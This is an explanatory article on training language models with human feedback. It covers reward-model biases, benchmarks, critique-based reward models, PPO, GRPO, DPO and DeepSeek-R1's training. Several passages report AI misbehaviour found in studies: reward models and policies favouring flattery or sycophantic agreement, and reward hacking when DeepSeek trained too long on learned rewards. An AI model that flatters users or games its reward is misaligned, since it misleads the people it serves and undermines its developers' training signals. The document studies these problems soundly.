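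The held-out groups also came from the same pool of contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). So the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model could predict the preferences of people with other backgrounds.

### What a single score leaves out

A comparison doesn't record why the labeller chose one response. The labeller might have preferred the accurate moon-landing answer for its facts, its length or its confident tone, and the loss is the same in each case.

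A comparison doesn't record how strong the preference was. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a short answer, and 40 strongly prefer a long one because the short one is useless to them. The fitted gap between the two scores is ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 in favour of the short answer. The gap would be the same if all 100 people found the two answers almost equally good and split 60 to 40 by chance.

People often disagree about which response is better. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed datasets in which several people had judged the same responses. In MultiPref, people took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. In another dataset, 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. People agreed far more about harm, with fully consistent judgments on 87% of pairs.

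These researchers built a reward model that produces a different score each time it runs, so a contested response can have one cluster of high scores and another of low ones. It averaged 66.2% across five benchmarks, against 62.3% for a conventional model trained on the same data. On one benchmark, letting it skip the 30% of decisions where it was least certain raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. But the clusters are only a loose guide to disagreement. They appeared for 63% of responses that had polarised people and 38% of those that people rated similarly. For reinforcement learning, the researchers still averaged the scores into one number.

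Predicting what one particular user wants is harder still. None of the models in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) exceeded 76% accuracy in any domain.

### Biases towards length, style and agreement

Because comparisons don't include reasons, a reward model can learn to reward any feature that is more common in preferred responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this using pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. For example, a language model rewrote an answer to make it wordier, then rewrote that version to remove the padding, so the model had rewritten both responses in the pair. Three people judged each pair.

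The choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The rate was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because people also liked lists.

The biases probably come partly from small imbalances in the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, labellers had chosen that response 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering version was the rejected one, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

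Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model was much more likely to choose the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove this bias, did the opposite and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

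All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. InstructGPT instead hedged too much, so the direction of this bias seems to depend on what the data favoured. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks among the features that can also raise a score.

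The bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could judge correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used many prompts that contained a misconception, and for each one compared 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

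People are partly responsible for this. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human judges chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would therefore reward some flattery.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by changing the network's internal representation. They found the direction that separated, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtracted the component along that direction before the network calculated the score. This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a point. It didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because the models also made less use of users' correct suggestions.

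Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens because a reward model relies on several features that occur together, each of which gives some evidence of quality. It cites an earlier experiment in which correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Reinforcement learning can exploit any error that remains.

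### What benchmarks can measure

The first widely used benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), gave the model a prompt with one good and one bad response and checked whether it scored the good one higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, is harder than the original. On most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations. The tests cover facts, maths, safety, relevance and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth set contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model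 doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

Models scored about 20 points lower on the newer benchmark than on the original. The best model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. Fein and colleagues report that it still led the public ranking in 2026, and that about 5 points separated the top five models.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high RewardBench 2 score predicts success in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from several other tests, and the quality of the chosen responses correlated closely with the score (0.87). The score was less predictive when they used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, and some of the highest scorers did badly because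 they had been built on a different base model from the policy. The benchmark can therefore identify poor reward models, but its highest scorers aren't reliably the best ones to train with.

More specialised tests target particular weaknesses. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real votes in which people preferred a shorter response to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will fail on these pairs. *OSReward* (2026) tests judgments about whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, just under the roughly 90% that developers commonly want before using a judge for training.

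### Reward models that write an analysis first

A **generative reward model** keeps the language model's original output layer. It reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique comparing them, and then names the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its choice matches the human label and 0 when it doesn't. They can also use it to score individual responses by running a tournament between them.

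Writing lets the model check a calculation or a fact before it decides, and larger models benefit more from this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both designs on seven benchmarks. The generative RM-R1 models rose from 57.6% at 7 billion parameters to 70.4% at 32 billion. Among models that output a single score, one with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7%, and one with 70 billion reached only 71.8%. The models had different training data, so the comparison is rough, but a single score looks like the better choice for a small model.

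Generative models also cost more to run, and their verdicts can depend on which response comes first. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), swapping the order changed a generative judge's verdict on 22% of items. It changed the verdict of a conventional reward model, which scores each response separately, on 0.2%.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides the judgment into criteria. For the bedtime story about the Moon, the criteria might include whether the story says that two astronauts walked on the surface and whether it uses words a six-year-old knows. A model checks each criterion, and the reward is often a weighted sum of the results. The rubric includes some of the reasons that a comparison leaves out, and developers can inspect the weights.

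*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows why inspection helps. The researchers fitted a rubric's weights to the preferences of Gemma, an open model from Google, when it was guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but sycophancy received a positive weight. Because the researchers could see this, they could refit the weights with a rule that undesirable behaviour must never have a positive weight. In an ordinary reward model, the same bias would be harder to find because it would be spread across billions of parameters.

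A rubric can still favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a case in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that a response met by including something, and longer responses met more of these criteria. Meeting the criteria about leaving something out was not linked to length, but those criteria carried little weight.

### Human critiques as supervision

A generative reward model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution. Its critique described both as accurate and praised the winner's better structure, whereas a human judge had preferred the same account because the other contained historical errors.

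To find out how often this happens, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques with critiques that people had written about the same pairs. When the verdict was correct, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own critiques were flawed, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. The method agreed with hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques, but it can count a sound criticism as flawed when the human judge didn't make the same point.

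In maths, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, but a verdict has only two possible values, so a guess is right half the time. Training that rewards correct verdicts therefore also reinforces bad critiques that reach the right one by chance.

The researchers' method, RM-NLHF, adds a reward for the critique:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ · c if the verdict is right

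Here λ sets how much the critique counts, and c is 1 if the model's critique is close enough to the human one and 0 otherwise. A language model extracts the main points of both critiques and calculates their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's points that the model made). The threshold for F1 is 0.5. If the person made two points and the model made three, including both of the person's, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, so the critique earns the bonus. If the model made four points and only one matched either of the person's two, F1 is 0.33 and the critique earns no bonus.

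Few datasets contain human critiques. The training set had 164,000 comparisons, but only one of its sources, HelpSteer3, included human critiques. For the other comparisons, a second model learned to predict the reward that a critique would have earned. The researchers had to keep training this second model because its accuracy fell as the reward model's critiques changed. Rewarding critiques only where a human one existed gave worse results than not rewarding critiques.

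The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on seven benchmarks average 63.4%, though the paper gives the average as 64.8%. The same training without the critique reward averaged 61.6%, so the gain in accuracy was modest. The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models to train policies and select answers. They trained one policy with each reward model and had four AI judges compare the two. The policy trained with critique rewards won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. When the reward models picked the best of eight programs, accuracy on a coding test rose from 77% to 86% with the model trained on critique rewards and fell to 75% with the other.

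Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number wastes most of what a critique contains. Their method turns critiques into rubrics. A large model first extracts the key points from 12,000 human critiques, and a rubric generator learns to produce such points from the prompt and the two responses alone. It can then write rubrics for another 48,000 comparisons that have no human critique. A verifier checks the reward model's critique against the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e points in these three groups, the critique's score is

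q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. As in RM-NLHF, the critique score q counts only when the verdict is right, and the total reward is then 1 + λq.

The rubric also helps when every attempt at a comparison reaches the wrong verdict, since all the rewards are then zero and provide no signal for reinforcement learning. EnGRICH gives the reward model one of its failed critiques with the verifier's marks against the rubric, but not the right answer, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the failed one. The rubric generator also keeps training, and gets a higher reward when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

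Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with six alternatives, including those in the table, on seven benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies for reward models built on two open models.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitation of human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
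| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitating human critiques made the smaller model slightly worse than it was with no training. RM-NLHF did about as well as training on verdicts alone, so its advantage in the original experiments may depend on the larger dataset or the base model. EnGRICH gained about 3 points in both cases.

Much of that gain depends on continuing to train the rubric generator. When Li and colleagues froze it after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7%, lower than with training on verdicts alone. When they removed the critique score but kept the second attempts, the average was 68.2%, and the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17% to 26%.

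Conventional reward models remain competitive. On RewardBench 2, EnGRICH's version of Qwen3-4B scored 65.4%, while Malik and colleagues recorded 75.5% for a single-score Skywork model with the same base. The training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

Li and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. One of their tests, IFEval, gives instructions that a program can check, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. The policy followed 84.8% of the prompts correctly before training. Training with the reward model that had learned from verdicts alone lowered this to 83.7%, while training with EnGRICH raised it to 87.1%.

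## Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation model

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model while paying a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify moving further from the imitation model. At β = 0.25, each additional nat of KL divergence must raise the average reward by at least 0.25.

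### The best possible policy

A short calculation finds the policy that maximises this objective. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one sum (leaving out x for brevity):

J(π) = − β · Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) looks like a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, fixes this:

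π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Substituting π* into the sum gives

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation line by line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and exp(r/β) is the evidence.

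Suppose the reference model gives one of three answers to the moon-landing request: a dull one with a reward of 0, a clear one with a reward of 1 or a vivid one with a reward of 2.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Clear | 0.4 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Vivid | 0.1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.93 |

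At β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.5, 0.4 · e ≈ 1.09 and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74. The vivid answer has the highest reward, but the clear one remains more probable because it was four times as probable under the reference model. At β = 0.25, the vivid answer gets almost all the probability. The average reward rises from 0.6 under the reference model to 1.10 at β = 1 and 1.93 at β = 0.25, with divergences from the reference model of 0.26 and 1.95 nats.

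Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor. This suits reward models, whose scores are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

If the reference model never gave the vivid answer, that answer's weight would be 0 · exp(2/β), which is zero for every β, so the best policy would never give it either, however high its reward. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one has much the same effect. If the vivid answer started at one in a million, its probability at β = 0.25 would be about 0.013%. It would become as likely as the clear answer only if β fell to about 0.08, where the penalty protects much less against errors in the reward model.

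In practice, sampling imposes a stricter limit. The policy has to write an answer before anything can score it, and would need about a million attempts to write this one. InstructGPT had 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning. The imitation stage therefore largely determines which answers reinforcement learning can find.

### One step of PPO

Nobody can list every possible response to compute Z, so developers move the policy towards π* by trial and error. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

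In each step, the policy first answers a batch of prompts. The software keeps the probabilities it used, which belong to the "old" policy π_old. The reward model then scores each finished answer. Ouyang and colleagues applied the KL penalty token by token, charging

β · ln[ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

The KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.69β for each token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and raises it by the same amount for each token that is half as probable. Over a whole answer, the penalty adds up to β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which averages to β times the KL divergence over answers sampled from the policy.

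A single score for an answer of several hundred tokens doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. If it predicts 1.2 after "They stayed on the Moon for" and 0.3 once "a month" is added, the words "a month" get an advantage of about −0.9. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model from a copy of the reward model, which had already learned to score answers.

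The update then changes the policy's parameters to increase

min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

averaged over all tokens. Aₜ is the token's advantage, and ρₜ is its new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had a probability of 0.10 can gain from rising to 0.12, but not from rising further. A bad token can gain from falling to 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so training can still correct it.

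Generating text is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. Clipping is useful here because the advantages are calculated from the old policy's answers and become a worse guide as the policy changes.

### One step of GRPO

A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so training with one requires much more memory and computation. Its predictions are also hard to get right when answers contain long reasoning, because the policy may later reverse what it wrote at the start. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of that name, gives these as reasons for using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model.

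GRPO has the policy answer the same prompt several times. With G answers and rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G) ) / std(r₁ … r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer shares its advantage. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes get a stronger push.

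The update uses the same clipped expression as PPO, then subtracts the KL penalty directly. For each answer, it estimates the divergence as

π_ref(y)/π(y) − ln[ π_ref(y)/π(y) ] − 1

This is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and its average over the policy's answers equals D(π ‖ π_ref). PPO instead subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this can discourage long answers, which would be a problem for a model that needs to reason at length.

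When the reward is learned, dividing by the standard deviation can turn noise in the scores of two equally good answers into a clear preference. Scores of 2.01 and 2.00, for example, produce the same advantages as scores of 3 and 2. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one doesn't have this problem.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a maths test, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting of λ = 0.95, where λ controls how far the advantages rely on the value model's later predictions. At λ = 1, where the advantages use the actual final reward, PPO came close to GRPO. GRPO's main benefit in this test was therefore that it needed less computation and tuning.

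### Best-of-n

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on its scores. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. OpenAI used this method in its web-browsing model, WebGPT.

A short argument shows how far this moves the output from the reference model. Rank every possible answer by its score and let u be the share of answers that score lower, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and its KL divergence from the original distribution is

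∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln( n · uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. The formula assumes no two samples tie, and the true figure is lower when ties are common. In the example with three answers, 64 samples include the vivid one 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is only 2.29 nats.

The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per question. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the reference model, which limits both the gain and the damage from a faulty reward model. It also requires n samples for every question, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning needs to generate only one answer.

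Rejection sampling avoids the recurring computation by fine-tuning the policy on the answers the reward model scores highest. Lambert recommends it as a natural step before full reinforcement learning because it needs only a reward model and the ordinary imitation loss.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. As *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes, it rests on the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

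r(x, y) = β · ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the prompt and the reference model, as *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) points out in its version of the derivation. It is therefore the same for both answers in a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels, leaving the loss

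− ln σ( β · ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · ln[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

where people preferred y_w to y_l. The policy now acts as its own reward model. In the table above, at β = 1, the vivid answer went from 0.1 to 0.318 and the dull one from 0.5 to 0.215. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.16 and −0.84, and the gap between them is 2, exactly the difference in reward.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it trains on a fixed dataset without generating text. But the policy's new answers get no scores unless developers collect more comparisons. The loss also depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so training can reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

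DPO remains in use alongside reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as an optional stage between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, useful for specific behaviour such as following precise instructions.

### The need for a competent start

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of 16, a policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6% of groups, compared with 93% for a policy that solves it 15% of the time. Developers call this the cold-start problem and usually address it by fine-tuning on demonstrations first.

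Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) show in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* how much reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with little mathematical reasoning in its pretraining, on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, the model began reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible reward and kept improving. Two methods that mixed demonstrations into reinforcement learning from the beginning started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining included far more maths, began reinforcement learning above 80%.

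Starting from a good model also shortens reinforcement learning. With a higher learning rate, 50 steps raised the Qwen model's average score on six maths tests from 52.2% to 55.6%, and the full 500 steps raised it to 57.0%.

The demonstrations may not need to show complete solutions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments on artificial reasoning tasks in which reinforcement learning generalised well if SFT had first taught the separate skills a task required, but poorly if SFT had taught full chains of reasoning.

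### DeepSeek-R1, with and without demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. They suspected that human examples would limit the policy, because people often leave out the checking and reconsidering that lead to an answer. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

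The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions.

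DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with demonstrations. To make these, it had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems several times each and kept the solutions that were correct and readable. People rewrote some of these in a more natural style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. Most of the reasoning in the demonstrations therefore came from reinforcement learning.

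The table shows scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, after correcting for answer length.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
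| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on reasoning and general tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on all tasks | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Demonstrations greatly improved instruction-following and general answers, for which R1-Zero had received no reward. They added little in maths, where the finished model beat R1-Zero by less than 2 points on AIME after much more training. On graduate-level science questions, the finished model scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

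The pretrained model behind R1-Zero had, in effect, already seen many demonstrations, so R1-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning can create reasoning from nothing. DeepSeek's researchers say that the pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, including many worked solutions. It also included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, which the company had not added on purpose. Before any further training, the model could solve about one AIME problem in six, so GRPO had successes to reinforce from the first step. By contrast, the Llama model that Chu and colleagues used made no progress on the card game without SFT.

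DeepSeek also penalised R1-Zero only weakly for moving away from its reference model. It set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. If each round reached its optimum, k rounds would produce a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), the same as a single round with a penalty of β/k. Such a weak penalty would be dangerous with a learned reward, because the policy could exploit the reward model's errors, but a correct answer to a maths problem is much harder to fake.

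### Verifiable rewards beside a learned reward

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the KL-penalised objective is the same for human preferences and verifiable rewards, except for the source of the reward r. Developers can therefore combine both kinds of reward in one training run.

In R1's training, for example, software checked the answers to 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. An answer that matched the known solution earned 1 and any other earned 0. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. Learned reward models scored the answers to another 66,000 questions that tested helpfulness on tasks such as creative writing and role-play, and to 12,000 that tested harmlessness.

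The final stage of reinforcement learning used

reward = r_reasoning + r_general + r_language

The first term comes from the checks and the second mainly from the reward models. The third is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language. Including this third term made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, while the safety reward model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers to provide training data for the helpfulness model, in place of human labellers. It judged each pair four times with the order randomised, and the researchers kept only clear preferences. They also made sure chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset, to avoid teaching a length bias.

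Guo and colleagues used the learned rewards for only the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, argues that the order also matters, because training with checks first secures fragile reasoning skills before the less reliable preference rewards are added.

A faulty program can still pass weak tests. DeepSeek's researchers had a model write test cases for some of their programming problems. They discarded any test that a known correct program failed, then selected tests that caught known faulty programs. Essays and advice don't have known right and wrong answers like these, and Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open challenge.

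### Variety, and what SFT scores predict

The formula for the best policy implies that reinforcement learning reduces variety. In the three-answer example, the reference model chose among the answers fairly evenly, while the best policy at β = 0.25 gave the vivid answer 93% of the time. A developer would want this if the vivid answer really is the best, but not if users would have liked a choice or if the policy abandons a method it would need for harder problems.

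Researchers measure this in maths with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With n attempts at a problem, c of them correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose one model solves every problem 10% of the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Their pass@1 scores are 10% and 50%, but their pass@64 scores are 99.9% and 50%. The model with the lower pass@1 has far more for reinforcement learning to work with.

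Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, converting pass@k into pass@1. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* also cites contrary evidence that trained models can produce solutions absent from the original model's output. Reinforcement learning doesn't always visibly reduce variety either. Limozin and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning after SFT.

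Kang and colleagues tested whether pass@k can also be used to choose an SFT model. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million hours of processor time, and compared scores on seven maths tests before and after GRPO. In one set of Llama models, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

Higher SFT scores were misleading in two cases. Training for eight passes over the same demonstrations produced better SFT scores than two passes, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly, but those models then gained less from GRPO than models trained on a mixture of lengths.

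The table shows how well three measures taken after SFT ranked the models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| What varied between the SFT models | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | – |
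| Choice of demonstrations | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | – |

The loss can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of demonstrations, because it also depends on how closely the held-out solutions resemble each model's training set.

These results complicate two earlier findings. Ren and colleagues showed that eight passes over long reasoning data were much better than one, but they did no reinforcement learning after SFT. InstructGPT's developers continued training despite a rising loss on held-out demonstrations because human ratings kept improving. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a sharp rise in that loss predicted smaller gains from reinforcement learning. Their work covers only maths and GRPO, so it doesn't show that InstructGPT's 16 passes were a mistake.

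*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* lists two other studies that found early SFT checkpoints to be better starting points. It also reports that in models that handle both images and text, SFT helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak, and could do harm when it was strong. Kang and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-4B, which scored much higher after SFT but did no better, and sometimes worse, after GRPO. How much imitation a model needs therefore depends on what it can already do.

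### Regressions on other tasks

Training on one set of tasks can make a model worse at others. After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to keep using more capable but less well-behaved models.

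Their remedy was to mix in some of the original pretraining. Alongside each PPO update, the model also trained to predict ordinary text, so that the full objective became

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[ ln π(z) ]

where z is text from the pretraining data and γ sets how much it counts. This version, called PPO-ptx, is the one OpenAI named InstructGPT. It reduced the losses on all the public tests and beat GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of the version without pretraining updates.

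Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining updates. Raising β reduced the reward considerably but never fully restored performance on the two reading tests, and measuring the divergence from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on their answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to control the model's behaviour on other kinds of text, whereas the pretraining updates train on such text directly.

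DeepSeek-R1's later stages also address forgetting, by training on a broader mixture of tasks. The second round of SFT used about 800,000 examples, including writing and general questions as well as reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than imitation, so the SFT stages may need this broader mixture most.

### Training on both objectives at once

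PPO-ptx already combined a prediction loss with a reward. In 2025, several groups went further and merged SFT on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The simplest version, in *SRFT* (2025), adds the two losses:

L = L_SFT + L_RL

The idea is that demonstrations can help with problems the policy never solves, while rewards correct the habits that imitation would copy. Other methods switch between the two. HPT, for example, trains on a demonstration when all of the policy's attempts at a problem fail, and uses GRPO otherwise. Prefix-RFT gives the policy the beginning of an expert's solution and has it write the rest. The HPT and Prefix-RFT papers both report better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

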